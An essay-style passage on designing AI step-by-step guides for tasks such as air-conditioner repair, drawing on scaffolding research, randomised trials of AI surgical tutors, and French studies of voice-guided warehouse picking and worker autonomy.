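1. The guide states the goal and the plan before the first step. If it has misunderstood what she wants, this is the cheapest moment to find out.
2. It marks steps that she can't undo before she takes them. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, a design blueprint for AI in augmented and virtual reality, proposes that an AI agent carrying out delegated tasks should seek approval and allow its actions to be rolled back. Nobody can roll back a cut wire, so the warning has to come first.
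3. It attaches a reason that she can check for herself. She can check "the new one must have the same number as the old one". She can't check "this is the right part for your model".
4. It says what would make the step wrong, as in "stop if the meter shows anything but zero". This turns a vague unease into a specific sign.
5. It accepts "no" without pressure. It may mention a danger once, but it doesn't repeat the instruction in a firmer voice or make her justify herself. Piumsomboon, drawing on philosophical work on manipulation, counts pressure as a form of it alongside trickery and bypassing a person's reasoning. Pressure in this sense needs no threat. It is enough that refusing becomes awkward.
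6. It offers another way to do the job, or a safe place to stop. Someone who refuses a step halfway through needs to know how to leave the machine so that nobody gets hurt.

A guide should ask her to decide only when she has a real choice. There have to be at least two things she could sensibly do, she has to understand how they differ, and the guide has to act on either answer. A guide that ended every instruction with "OK?" would ask her permission twenty times in one repair and give her nothing to decide. She would soon be saying yes just to hear the next step, much as the warehouse pickers recited their codes without looking at the shelf. Designers can test a question by writing down what the guide would do if she said no. If it would only repeat the instruction, they should delete the question.

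The guide should give some steps as plain instructions rather than questions. Asking "Would you like to discharge the capacitor?" suggests that reaching in without discharging it would be reasonable, when the person's real choice is between discharging it and stopping. The guide can hold back the next step until the meter shows that the charge has gone, which Piumsomboon calls "step gating" in an example about a trainee electrician. This leaves the decision with the person, who can still walk away.

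### The air conditioner with the decisions left to her

The guide begins with the plan: "You want cold air tonight, and the most likely fault is a worn capacitor. We'd cut the power, drain the old one, and fit a new one, which should take about forty minutes. Draining the old one needs real care because it can give you a dangerous shock. You could also call a technician, who could probably come tomorrow. Which would you rather do?" She decides to try it herself.

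The labels on the breaker box have faded, and the guide tells her, "Turn off the main switch. That cuts power to the whole house, so don't do it if anyone depends on something plugged in." She says no, because her father uses an oxygen machine. The guide doesn't ask whether the machine has a battery. "Then leave it on," it says. "There should be a small box on the wall next to the outdoor unit that cuts power to that unit alone. Let's look for it." She finds the box and pulls out the disconnect, and the guide warns her to keep her fingers out of the box because part of it is still live.

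The next few instructions are as short as the terse guide's. She removes the panel and puts the meter's probes where the guide shows her. The guide tells her, "It should read zero. If it doesn't, stop and step back." The meter reads zero.

The guide slows down again at the capacitor. "Don't touch the metal. It can hold a charge even with the power off. Put the tool across the two points I've marked, then we'll measure it. If you'd rather not, you can safely stop here by putting the panel back on and leaving the power off." She discharges it, and the meter shows that the charge is gone. Before she pulls off the wires, the guide has her photograph them, because afterwards nothing on the machine will show where each one went.

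Next they come to the label, which the guide has misread as 35. "The new capacitor has to have the same number before the µF as the old one. Wipe the label and tell me what you see." She reads out 45. "I had read it as 35," the guide says. "The label was dirty, and I think you're right. Have one more look, then find a 45 in your box." Unlike the terse guide, this one tells her its own reading, so she learns that it can misread a label, which is worth knowing before she trusts it about the wires.

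### Reasons take time

Explaining every step slows the work down. If the repair has twenty steps and each comes with a ten-second explanation, she spends more than three minutes listening. That is irritating in a forty-minute job, but it would be absurd in a warehouse, where a worker who made 150 picks an hour would spend 25 minutes of each hour listening to explanations. Constant explanation may also defeat its purpose, because she may only half listen to the warning about stored charge if it comes after a dozen reasons that didn't matter.

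The reply is to give reasons only for steps that are risky, irreversible or uncertain. In the repair above, the guide explained itself at the main switch, the discharge, the wires and the label. Otherwise it told her what to do, and she could ask "why?" at any point. At most of the steps it explained, the terse guide would also expect a check to save time, so in practice the two guides would often sound alike. They would differ where an explanation saves no time but the decision is still hers. For example, the terse guide has no reason to mention the technician if it expects the repair to go well.

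A guide that explains its reasons only when in doubt has to know which steps are uncertain, and it can be confidently wrong. If it had been sure of the 35, it would have stayed quiet when an explanation was needed. It is safer to go by the consequences of a mistake. Designers can list in advance the steps where a mistake would hurt someone or ruin a part, and attach a check to each, however confident the guide is. For a repair that nobody prepared for, the guide would have to make that list itself, and it could leave something out.

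A person who says "Just tell me what to do" has also made a decision, and a guide that responds with a talk about her autonomy ignores that decision. The guide should drop the optional explanations but keep the warnings about danger and about steps she can't undo, so it would still tell her what the main switch turns off.

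## The view that the guide should teach and then withdraw

The trainee at the repair company might also say "Just tell me what to do", which would be reasonable on a hot afternoon with three customers waiting. But she will replace several capacitors this week and several more next week, so it matters what she learns from each repair. On this view, a guide has failed her if it takes her safely through a hundred repairs but she can't do the next one without it, even if all hundred air conditioners work.

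Defenders of this view judge a guide by how well a person performs once the guide is gone. A person can do much better with a guide's help without improving at the task on their own. To improve both kinds of performance, the guide has to reduce its help in planned stages as the person becomes able to do without it, which teachers call fading.

### Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development

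The idea of fading owes much to *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), in which the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor taught 30 children, aged three to five, to build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone, and tried spoken help before helping with the blocks. She spent much of her effort with the three-year-olds keeping them interested in the pyramid. The four-year-olds mostly needed spoken corrections, and the five-year-olds mostly wanted her to confirm that they had got it right.

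Wood, Bruner and Ross called this kind of help "scaffolding", after the frame that builders put up around a wall and later take down. They listed six things a tutor does: get the learner interested, cut the task down to a manageable size, keep them on course, point out the features that matter, keep frustration in check, and demonstrate. A navigation app cuts the task down by announcing one turn at a time, but it doesn't point out the church or bridge that would help the driver find the way next time.

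The tutor also needs a rule for when to help. Wood later worked with Heather Wood and David Middleton to test the rule of giving more help after a failure and less after a success. In their 1978 experiment, children whose tutor followed this rule did better when they built the pyramid alone than children whose tutor only explained, only demonstrated, or switched between the two regardless of how the child was doing.

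The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had already offered a way to describe the tasks worth this effort. He defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer. In *Mind in Society*, a collection of his work published in English in 1978, he imagines two ten-year-olds who can both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old on their own. With some help, one can solve problems meant for nine-year-olds and the other can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds. A test of what they can do alone would miss this difference, which a teacher can use to decide what to try next.

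In her first week, the trainee can't replace a capacitor alone but can with prompting, so the job is in her zone. Tracing an intermittent fault through a control board probably isn't, because even with good hints she would only be copying movements. A month later, she should be able to replace the capacitor alone, and tracing the fault may be in her zone. A guide that gave her the same instructions all year would treat her as if she were still in her first week.

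### Does constant help get in the way of learning?

In 1984 Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter reviewed decades of experiments on how people learn movements, and noticed that researchers had often judged feedback by how well people performed while they were still receiving it. That measure can mislead. Someone who hears "too far left" after every throw will soon throw more accurately, but may be relying on the voice rather than learning how a good throw feels. The review's guidance hypothesis is that frequent feedback improves performance during practice but can worsen it once the feedback stops.

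Carolee Winstein and Schmidt found support for this in 1990, when they taught people to move a lever in a set pattern. One group got feedback after every attempt, while the other got it less and less often, after about half the attempts overall. The group with less feedback did better in a later test without feedback.

The hypothesis has held up less well for skills harder than moving a lever. In 1998, Gabriele Wulf, Charles Shea and Sabine Matschiner had 27 people practice on a ski simulator and told some of them, as they moved, how well they were timing the push of their legs. After two days of practice, everyone returned for a test without feedback. People who had received feedback on every attempt did better than those who had received none, and people who had received it on half their attempts fell in between. Wulf and Shea later argued that principles drawn from simple laboratory movements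 don't reliably carry over to complex skills. A beginner on skis has so much to control at once that they may need frequent feedback to learn at all, at least until they reach some competence.

This later work supports giving a beginner plenty of help and then reducing it, rather than giving little from the start. But these experiments dealt with feedback about a movement the learner had already chosen, whereas a step-by-step guide chooses the movement in advance. That could make dependence worse, since the learner has even less to work out. Still, the hospital residents who practised heart ultrasound with on-screen guidance became faster on a different scanner, so people can learn something even under constant direction.

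### Three levels of help at a workbench

*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, November 2026) reports a small experiment comparing three levels of guidance from a system much like the camera-equipped guides in the earlier examples. Eight employees of an Italian research institute, none with assembly experience, put together and took apart a pneumatic piston while an overhead camera followed their hands and the parts. With full guidance, a screen highlighted the next part, projected its correct position, gave written steps and looped a video of an expert. With medium guidance, it showed a table of written steps and results. With no guidance, it showed only the name of the current stage and whether the person had passed it.

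Across 70 trials, people moved more smoothly with full guidance. Their smoothness score, which combined jerkiness, pauses, brief stops and detours, was 0.27 points lower with medium guidance and 0.42 points lower with no guidance. These units have no everyday meaning. The difference was clearest for jerkiness and brief stops. Delphin and colleagues found no difference in completion time after adjusting for practice and the type of task. They also found no difference in the number of failed stages, with 11 under full guidance and 9 under each of the other two levels.

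The benefit was modest, since participants moved their hands more smoothly but finished no sooner and made no fewer mistakes. The study can't show whether full guidance helped or harmed learning, because everyone switched between the three levels and could carry what they had learned from one to the next. The researchers also didn't test what people remembered later. The participants' preferences fit the case for gradually withdrawing guidance. Five of the eight thought medium guidance was best for learning, but for daily use four preferred no guidance and only one wanted full guidance.

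Even in the "no guidance" condition, the screen turned red when a stage failed. A guide that had withdrawn would behave in roughly the same way, which works only if it can recognise an error. In validation images, this one recognised the orientation of two metal covers more than 95% of the time. The piston rod had three possible orientations, and the guide recognised the right one only 28.5% of the time, no better than chance. A silent guide with that weakness would give the worker false confidence, since she would take its silence to mean that the rod was in correctly.

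In Self++, Piumsomboon has the guide withdraw gradually through three roles. The Tutor reduces a novice's uncertainty by keeping them on a narrow, safe path. A trainee electrician, for example, sees arrows and a ghostly pair of hands demonstrating each movement. The Skill Builder varies the task and gives feedback, such as a map of accuracy laid over a practice mannequin while a trainee doctor works. The Coach helps someone who is already competent to correct themselves under pressure, as when a cellist receives feedback on intonation during a performance. Support can increase again if the person struggles. Piumsomboon argues that fixed help eventually fails because it is intrusive for someone who has improved and too little for someone who hasn't. Self++ is a design proposal, though, and the hard part is deciding when to move someone from one role to the next.

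### Learning to remove a simulated brain tumour

Surgery is a better test, because surgeons must eventually operate without a tutor and simulators can record their every movement. A laboratory at McGill University has run several randomised trials of AI tutoring on the same virtual-reality simulator. The student removes a tumour from the surface of a simulated brain, using a suction device and forceps that seal blood vessels. The handles push back as tissue would. After several five-minute practice operations, the student attempts a longer and more realistic one without help. An AI system scores the student's movements on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

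Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction on Learning Simulated Surgical Skills*, divided 70 medical students into three groups, taught by an AI tutor, by a human expert watching remotely, or not at all. The AI and the expert gave feedback between attempts, so the students always operated unguided. The AI tutor taught students how to move the instruments only after they had reached expert level on bleeding and force, and 14 of its 23 students completed both stages. In a realistic simulated operation, the AI-taught students scored 0.53 points higher than those taught by an expert.

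The scoring behind this apparently large lead favoured the AI. Four of the 16 measurements in the score were things the AI tutor had taught, and the human instructors didn't know what the score measured. When experts rated videos of the realistic operation without knowing who had taught whom, they gave the AI group 4.63 out of 7 and the expert-taught group 4.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only the expert-taught students were significantly better than untaught ones at handling instruments, an improvement the AI score had not detected. Of the 23 students who had the AI tutor, 22 said they would prefer to learn from both the AI and human instructors.

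*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial that tested teaching during the operation. It randomly assigned 97 students to a talking AI tutor, an expert standing beside them, or feedback only after each attempt. The AI tutor assessed the student every 0.2 seconds and spoke if a measurement stayed too far from expert level for one second. In the last guided practice, its students scored 0.33 points higher than the expert's students. Students with a human teacher had started to press harder with the forceps and put healthy tissue at greater risk, perhaps because an onlooker can't see force. But in the realistic operation, where neither the tutor nor the expert spoke, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly.

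Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, then gave human teachers the measurements they had lacked. The study divided 87 students into three groups. The first heard the AI tutor. The second heard a neurosurgical resident read out the tutor's exact words whenever it detected an error. In the third, a resident received the same alerts but could say anything. The table compares one group's lead over another in the last guided practice with its lead in the realistic operation, which students performed without guidance.

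| Comparison | Lead with guidance | Lead without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor over expert in person (Yilmaz and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.03, not significant |
| Expert reading the AI's words over AI tutor (Giglio and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.03, not significant |
| Expert using own words over AI tutor (Giglio and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.20 |

In two of the three comparisons, a clear lead in assisted performance almost disappeared when the students worked alone. The exception was the comparison involving the resident who was free to choose the words. Anyone who looked only at the guided practice would have fairly confidently recommended the wrong thing.

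The tutor's script suggests why. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the same trial, printed all six of the tutor's instructions. One was "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance." A student who is already causing bleeding learns from this that it hurts their performance, but not what caused it. A person who has watched the last thirty seconds can explain the cause. Students who heard such personal advice needed a third fewer corrections in their second guided practice than in their first, and ended up using less suction force than the AI-taught group.

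Because the tutor spoke only when it detected an error, its help faded by itself as students improved. But with this kind of help, students may come to wait for corrections instead of checking for errors themselves. A guide could give them practice at noticing errors by asking "Is anything wrong?" before saying what is wrong.

The evidence for the advantage of personal advice is thin. One resident taught all the students who received it, so the trial can't separate the benefit of letting a teacher speak freely from the benefit of having a good teacher. The three groups' overall scores also did not differ significantly in an extra, unguided practice operation just before the realistic one. Giglio and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain this. Students who received personal advice also found the task more mentally demanding and reported more frustration and fear than the AI-taught students.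 That may be part of learning, but it could drive people away from a guide they can switch off.

The trials don't show that feedback between attempts is better than live guidance, either. In the trial by Yilmaz and colleagues, students who got feedback only after each attempt had the lowest average score in the realistic operation, and experts rated them below the students taught by the talking tutor. All three trials also held the final test at the end of a single session. The guidance hypothesis is about what students retain later, and none of the researchers brought them back a week afterwards to test that.

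### What the tutor taught by accident

The students in the 2022 trial had learned more than their tutor's four lessons. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) used the trial's recordings to compare the 23 AI-taught students with the 23 who had received no teaching and with 14 neurosurgeons, on 180 measurements of each operation. Fifty-two measurements that the tutor had never mentioned changed significantly in the AI-taught group but not in the untaught group.

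The AI-taught students did less damage to healthy brain tissue and reached the neurosurgeons' level on that measure. But they moved their dominant hand more slowly than the untaught students and removed the tumour less efficiently. The untaught students got faster at removing it with practice, whereas the AI-taught students did not and finished further below the expert standard.

The tutor never told students to slow down. It taught them to limit bleeding, control the force and acceleration of the other hand, and keep the two instruments close together. An algorithm had picked these four targets because they best distinguished experts from novices. A student could meet all four by being very careful, and the tutor had no target for removing the tumour. Giving up some speed for safety may be right for a beginner, but nobody had decided that the tutor should teach this.

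Fifty-two is probably an overestimate, because the researchers didn't correct for making so many comparisons. With 180 measurements, about nine would cross the usual threshold by chance. Expert raters also judged that the AI-taught students moved more economically than the untaught ones, which suggests they had not become clumsy. Still, the slower tumour removal shows a danger for any guide that teaches to measured targets. If the trainee's guide rewarded her for touching nothing live and matching every label, she might learn to do both perfectly but take three hours over each repair.

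A related worry is that repetition lets people perform a task automatically without being able to switch to deliberate thought when something goes wrong. *The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the tutor used in the 2022 trial, makes this point and gives the example of an experienced driver whose car begins to slide on ice. A surgeon needs skill for the routine part of an operation and judgment for an unexpected bleed, and practice on identical tumours mainly builds the skill. To build both, a guide would have to vary the problem, as the Skill Builder in Self++ does, and occasionally include a case where the usual procedure is wrong.

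### From the simulator to the patient

Two meta-analyses published in 2026 examined AI tutoring. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction on learning simulated general surgical skills*, could combine only four studies, with 268 participants. Experts rated the AI-taught trainees 0.20 points higher, but Hanna and colleagues consider the value of this gain uncertain, and it depended on one study with a high risk of bias. The AI-taught trainees also spent more mental effort on making sense of the instruction. The other meta-analysis, *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, covered 12 randomised trials of training in clinical simulation. AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but not significantly different for assessment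 and diagnosis. This is roughly what one would expect if AI tutors are better at correcting physical technique than at developing judgment, though a null result in a small group of trials is weak support.

All of this evidence comes from simulators. Evidence from patients is much scarcer and mostly concerns coaching after the operation. Hanna and colleagues describe a randomised trial in China with 18 surgeons learning to remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery. Each performed five supervised operations. After surgery, one group had half-hour coaching sessions based on an AI system's report of the operation, while the other studied alone. The coached surgeons improved more in performance and safety, but they had a coach as well as a report, so the trial doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

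AI systems can also mark safe and dangerous areas on the surgeon's screen, which is closer to step-by-step guidance. Researchers have tested these systems mainly on recorded video. In one such study, 12 medical students watched a stomach operation and drew where they would cut, first unaided and then with an AI overlay that coloured the anatomy. Their lines moved closer to the experts' lines. The students had the overlay when they improved, so the result doesn't show that they learned to draw better lines without it. Practice may also have helped, because they had all drawn the lines once already. None of the studies that Hanna and colleagues describe tested an AI that told trainees what to do next while they operated on a patient.

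Even a well-tested tutor couldn't behave in an operating theatre as it does on a simulator. Letting a student make a mistake and discover it is good teaching on a virtual brain, but with a real patient a supervisor has to step in before the mistake. Surgical training therefore gives trainees more responsibility as they prove themselves, under a senior surgeon who can take over. A guide for repairs should likewise hold back only when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

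### Three repairs with less help each time

During the trainee's first repair, the guide gives every instruction, with a short reason for the ones she will need to remember. It says, "Pull out the disconnect. Now test with the meter, because a switch can fail." It has her discharge the capacitor, measure it, photograph the wires, and read out the number on the old part. When the cold air comes on, the guide asks her to list what she did, in order. She forgets the photograph, and the guide reminds her. This takes half a minute, and it is the first time she has had to recall the procedure herself.

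Two days later, at another house, the guide begins, "You've done one of these. What comes first?" She says she should pull the disconnect, and does. The meter reads zero. "How do you know the meter is working?" the guide asks. She doesn't know. "Try it on something you know is live, then test here again." Before she gets to the capacitor, the guide asks what could still hurt her with the power off. She suggests the fan blades. "Keep your hands out for now," it says. "Which part stores electricity?" She names the capacitor. If she had been wrong a second time, the guide would have told her the answer, because it would be unsafe to keep her guessing beside a charged capacitor.

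For the third repair, the guide says it will speak only if she asks or is about to get hurt. She cuts the power, tests the meter and opens the panel. Then the discharge tool slips off one terminal without her noticing, and she reaches in.

"Stop. Hands out. Measure it."

The meter shows more than 300 volts. She discharges the capacitor properly, measures again, and carries on in silence. The guide has misread the old label as 35, and the camera shows her choosing a 45. The wrong part could damage the motor but can't hurt anyone while the power is off, so the guide waits to see whether she checks the number herself. She finishes without mentioning the number. Before she restores the power, the guide says, "I read 35 on the old one, and you've fitted a 45. What do you read?" She wipes the old capacitor, holds it up to the camera and correctly reads 45, so this time she could have found the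 right part without the guide.

Three repairs are far too few in practice. The guide would keep her at each stage until she had managed several jobs in a row, and would go back a stage after a long holiday or on an unfamiliar machine. It would also need to withhold help on an occasional repair, with a supervisor nearby, because success with prompts is weak evidence of what she can do without them. The near miss should count against her moving on, even if the rest of the repair went well.

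### People who don't want a lesson

The homeowner who asked for a repair and wants cold air by evening would find it maddening to be given a course instead. Defenders of both earlier views would also count the unrequested lesson against the guide.

For most people, the guide would address this complaint by asking one question before the work starts: "Would you like to learn to do this yourself, or just get it done?" It should remember the answer for that kind of job and not ask again unless the person brings it up.

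The homeowner and the trainee might sensibly give different answers because the trainee does repairs far more often. Suppose the lessons add 20 minutes in total, and that in one repair in 50 the guide loses its connection or makes a mistake that a trained person could put right, while an untrained person would lose two hours. Training then saves an average of 120 ÷ 50 = 2.4 minutes per repair, so after nine repairs the lessons have saved more time than they took. The trainee will do nine repairs within a few weeks. The homeowner, at one repair every ten years, would need most of a century, and would have forgotten the lessons long before then. This calculation leaves out injuries, which would favour teaching, and any pleasure or boredom in learning.

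For some people, independence means having the guide available. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that gives step-by-step help on request to people who use a screen reader, software that turns what is on a computer screen into speech. Twelve screen-reader users completed more of their unfamiliar tasks with it than with their usual tools, and found the work less tiring and frustrating. Chen and colleagues designed it to guide people through a task rather than do it for them, partly to build their competence. But much of the difficulty comes from software designed for people who can see, and would remain after a guide withdrew on schedule, so here the user should decide when the help stops.

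The case for teaching is strongest when the person must later work alone or supervise others. The trainee may have to work in a basement with no signal, on a unit the guide has never handled. In ten years she may be checking the work of six novices in smart glasses, and she will need to notice when a guide has given one of them a bad instruction. Kaufman expects guided novices to take over most of a trade's work and leave the hardest 10% to professionals, but people usually learn to do the hardest tenth by doing much of the rest. If the guides direct all the routine repairs and teach nobody, the company will run short of people for the difficult ones as its older technicians retire. Experience may not protect skill for good either, since a study of colonoscopy suggests that even practised doctors can lose some of their skill after working with AI.

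The single question is not quite enough here, because a beginner can't easily know what she will need in ten years. The guide can help by adding a fact to the question, such as "From next month you'll be doing these alone." A company that wants supervisors later could also make some teaching part of the job, as hospitals do. But the lessons would slow her down for her first few weeks, and if her employer times every visit, she has a good reason to choose "just get it done" even if she would like to learn.

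## The view that the employer's rules matter more than the guide's manner

Suppose the repair company gives its trainee the most considerate guide possible. It explains the risky steps, accepts "no" without argument and offers to teach. But the company allows 45 minutes per visit and takes $20 off her bonus whenever she runs over. On one visit, the guide tells her to fit a 35-microfarad capacitor, but the number on the old one looks to her like 45. Sorting it out would take ten minutes, because the light is bad and the other capacitors are at the bottom of a crate in the van.

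Those ten minutes are worth spending for the company. If there is an even chance that she is right, and a burnt-out motor would mean a two-hour return visit, checking saves an hour on average. But the trainee doesn't get that hour. Checking would lose her the $20, and if the motor fails next summer, nobody will connect it with her, so she fits the 35.

On this view, concern about the guide's manner is misplaced. The trainee noticed the mismatch, and the guide would have accepted her refusal, but the bonus rule kept her from refusing. Only the company can change that rule, for example by stopping the clock whenever a technician questions a part.

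### Planning in the office

The classic statement of this position is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a former metalworker. Braverman started from the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an early twentieth-century engineer who wanted managers to collect what craftsmen knew, plan every job in an office, and give each worker written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. A machinist who plans his own work has some power over his employer, who can't easily tell how long the job should take or find someone else who knows how to do it. Once managers have the plan, they can set the pace and hire someone cheaper to follow it.

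Taylor used instruction cards to separate planning from doing the work. A guide that plans each movement and speaks it into a worker's ear takes that separation much further, and a polite manner doesn't reverse it. A worker who hears the reason for an instruction understands the plan better, but she still has no part in making it, and the company can still replace her with anyone who can follow the headset's instructions.

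In *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow calls the result a "reverse centaur". He means a machine with a person to help it, the reverse of a "centaur", which is a person with a machine to help them. His example is an Amazon delivery driver whose van has cameras that monitor the driver's eyes and mouth. The driver is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch.

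Doctorow argues that an employer can use the same software in two ways. A hospital could buy an AI that gives its radiologists a second opinion, and accept that they will read fewer scans a day because disagreements take time to settle. Or it could dismiss most of the radiologists, have the rest approve the AI's readings quickly, and blame them when it misses a tumour. Radiologists at both hospitals would formally be allowed to overrule the AI, but only the first hospital would give them time to do it.

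Braverman's critics complained that he made workers sound too passive. The sociologist Michael Burawoy operated machines in a Chicago engine plant in the 1970s. His *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes how he and his workmates turned beating the piece rate into a game, which made the shift bearable but also kept output high. Warehouses are a good place to see which account fits guided work, because pickers there have followed spoken instructions for more than twenty years.

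### A hundred and twenty parcels by headset

*Préparation de commandes guidée par reconnaissance vocale*, a safety sheet from INRS, France's national institute for research on workplace health and safety, describes a typical voice-picking exchange. A new picker first records about forty words, including the ten digits, so that the software can handle their accent. At the start of a shift, the headset gives the picker's name, asks for silence while it measures the background noise, and has the picker say "zero, one, two". It then announces the job, one pallet and 120 parcels, and the picker says "OK" to each item.

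The headset announces aisle 10, and the picker says "OK" and drives there. Next it announces location 215, and the picker has to find the label on the rack and read out its check code, "six, three". The headset gives the quantity, two parcels, only if the code is right. The picker loads them, says "two", and hears the next instruction. Just over ninety exchanges later, the headset names a loading dock, the picker reads out another code to confirm that the pallet has reached it, and the next job begins.

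The code guards against wrong turns, but the picker learns about the load only one location at a time. The other commands INRS gives as examples, "repeat", "pause" and "end of order", don't let the picker object that a crate of bottles is about to go on top of the crisps.

### What INRS found

INRS published the sheet in April 2009 and updated it in February 2015, so it describes an older generation of equipment. Its findings are mixed. Pickers felt the system shared out orders fairly, and some felt that using new technology raised their standing. The headset freed both hands for lifting and opened the job to people with few or no qualifications and to speakers of other languages.

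However, pickers reported that they had lost their autonomy, although they could stop the system at any time. They could no longer see the whole order, which they needed for planning a pallet, and they talked less to colleagues and managers. Some caught themselves repeating the codes outside work.

Govaere, in *La préparation de commandes en Logistique* (2009), reports the INRS research behind much of the sheet. The researchers filmed about ten volunteers at each of five warehouses and followed two of the sites through a change of system. Pickers handled 1,155 parcels in a seven-hour day with printed labels and 1,267 with headsets, about 10% more. With headsets, they also switched from one kind of action to another every 15 seconds on average, instead of every 35.

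With the labels, pickers had worked out ways to spare their backs. They would fetch a 25-kilogram sack of rice early so that it went at the bottom of the pallet and nobody had to lift it to head height, and they parked the truck where they wouldn't have to walk with a heavy load. Govaere saw pickers with headsets do none of this, and saw no new skill that spared their backs instead. Because the software now fixed the order of the picks, they also had to do about 30% more rearranging of parcels already on the pallet. In an illustrative calculation using two-kilogram parcels, Govaere estimates that a day's lifting rises from about 2.3 tonnes to 3.3. The rearranging adds more than three times as much weight as the extra output does.

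Pickers generally liked the headsets for the first few months. After about a year, some began to complain of stress and irritation, and the complaints spread. Two-thirds of the pickers with headsets wanted a different job in the company, while 70% of those with labels wanted to stay in theirs. Only one of the five warehouses had kept its labels, so part of that gap may come from differences between warehouses.

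Yet the pickers who had switched to headsets didn't want the labels back. Govaere suggests this could be because higher output meant higher bonuses. If so, the pay rule was enough to make people prefer a system that many of them found tiring.

### A sociologist among the pickers

David Gaborieau, a sociologist, worked as a picker in three French supermarket warehouses for two or three months each. He described the work in a talk later published by the Centre d’études de l’emploi et du travail, a French employment research centre. Before the headsets, each picker carried a paper list of a shop's whole order and chose a route through the warehouse to build a "belle palette", or beautiful pallet. Pickers compared this to Tetris. They put the heavy and bulky parcels at the bottom. A good pallet stayed intact around the warehouse corners, on the lorry and when someone at the shop cut off the plastic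 film, so a picker who built one carefully was also looking after the driver and the shop staff.

The headsets took that skill out of the job, along with the need to know the dock staff, the lorry times and the state of the stock. The remaining skill was speed, the knack of taking parcel after parcel without stopping to think, which pickers call "tac tac tac". They make a game of comparing their daily totals. Some younger ones still try to build a beautiful pallet against the headset's instructions, but as a game to pass the time. Both games resemble those Burawoy described.

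The pickers also resisted. In the early days, some sat in the break room, said "OK" to every instruction, and wrote down the whole order. Then they took off the headset and worked from their own list. When managers noticed, the warehouses introduced the check codes. Some pickers then learned a great many codes by heart, so most warehouses now change them every week or month.

The codes were a check that protected the customer, but by Gaborieau's account they were also there to keep workers to the script and stop them planning their own work. Memorising the codes was therefore a way around that restriction, even though reciting them looks like carelessness.

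Others made fun of the system. The software recognises only sounds, so a picker can answer "deux-deux" with "neuneu", roughly "dimwit", and carry on working. Gaborieau heard many such jokes, a lot of them sexist, and sees them more as coping than as resistance. The most effective response was to leave. Pickers could see what the work did to their colleagues' bodies, and most of those he asked about the future wanted to leave. Turnover is so high that few people now remember working any other way.

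Gaborieau's evidence on pace fits the view that the employer's rules matter most. A supervisor could look up what each picker was doing every 15 to 20 seconds but seldom did. Most pickers were on the minimum wage, and bonuses of up to €300 kept them working fast without close supervision. They were free to take off the headset and talk to a colleague, but they lost money by doing so. Some agency workers chose to spend two or three months a year in a warehouse without productivity bonuses so they could rest, then went back to the better-paid ones.

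Two other details support this view. Warehouses wanted software that let pickers build stable pallets, but it followed the order of the supermarkets' shelves because the supermarkets wanted parcels to arrive that way. A more polite headset would have given pickers the same awkward sequence. Later, some warehouses bought machines to wrap the pallets in film, because wrapping by hand raised pickers' heart rates faster than any other task. Employers filled the time saved with more picking, and pickers lost the one task they could do with the headset off.

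This evidence comes from one researcher's fieldwork in one part of the trade, and Gaborieau warned that conditions differ widely between warehouses. He also observed headsets and bonuses together, so a warehouse with the same headsets but no bonuses would be a better test of which one caused the harm.

### When pickers get more say

In *Is it good to have a choice?* (2025), De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues at Hasselt University in Belgium changed one rule of a warehouse job and left the rest alone. Warehouse software usually assigns each picker the next order. Their system let pickers returning to the depot choose from a small selection, so that a short person could pass over an order full of top-shelf parcels. Eighteen permanent employees of a working warehouse tried the job both with and without the choice. With the choice, job satisfaction and motivation rose and productivity didn't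 suffer, and the company kept the system. The physical benefits fell just short of statistical significance.

The team also ran a laboratory version with 165 logistics students, which *Involving order pickers in operational decisions* (De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues) describes briefly. According to the *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy*, wellbeing improved significantly in both the laboratory and the warehouse, while productivity remained stable. *Sustained Success or Fading Spark?* (De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects were still there after six months in a real warehouse, which suggests that novelty alone doesn't explain the good results of the first three weeks.

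Eighteen volunteers are too few to rule out a small loss of output, which would matter to a large warehouse. The choice was also modest, since pickers could decide which order to do next but not how many to do in a day. Still, a company gave up some control over planning, apparently without losing output, which counts against the claim by some managers that efficiency requires a script.

Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues (2024) tested control within the task in a larger experiment, reported in *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom*. In a small test warehouse, 352 vocational students in the Netherlands collected products while a robotic vehicle carried the crates. Half walked behind the vehicle and read each order from a tablet mounted on it. The other half walked in front, with a phone on one arm that also showed the next order. Within each half, some people had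 to pick 77 products and others 231.

| | Walked behind | Walked in front |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, 77 products | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| Correct picks, 231 products | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 77 products | 2.55 | 1.88 |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 231 products | 2.17 | 1.89 |

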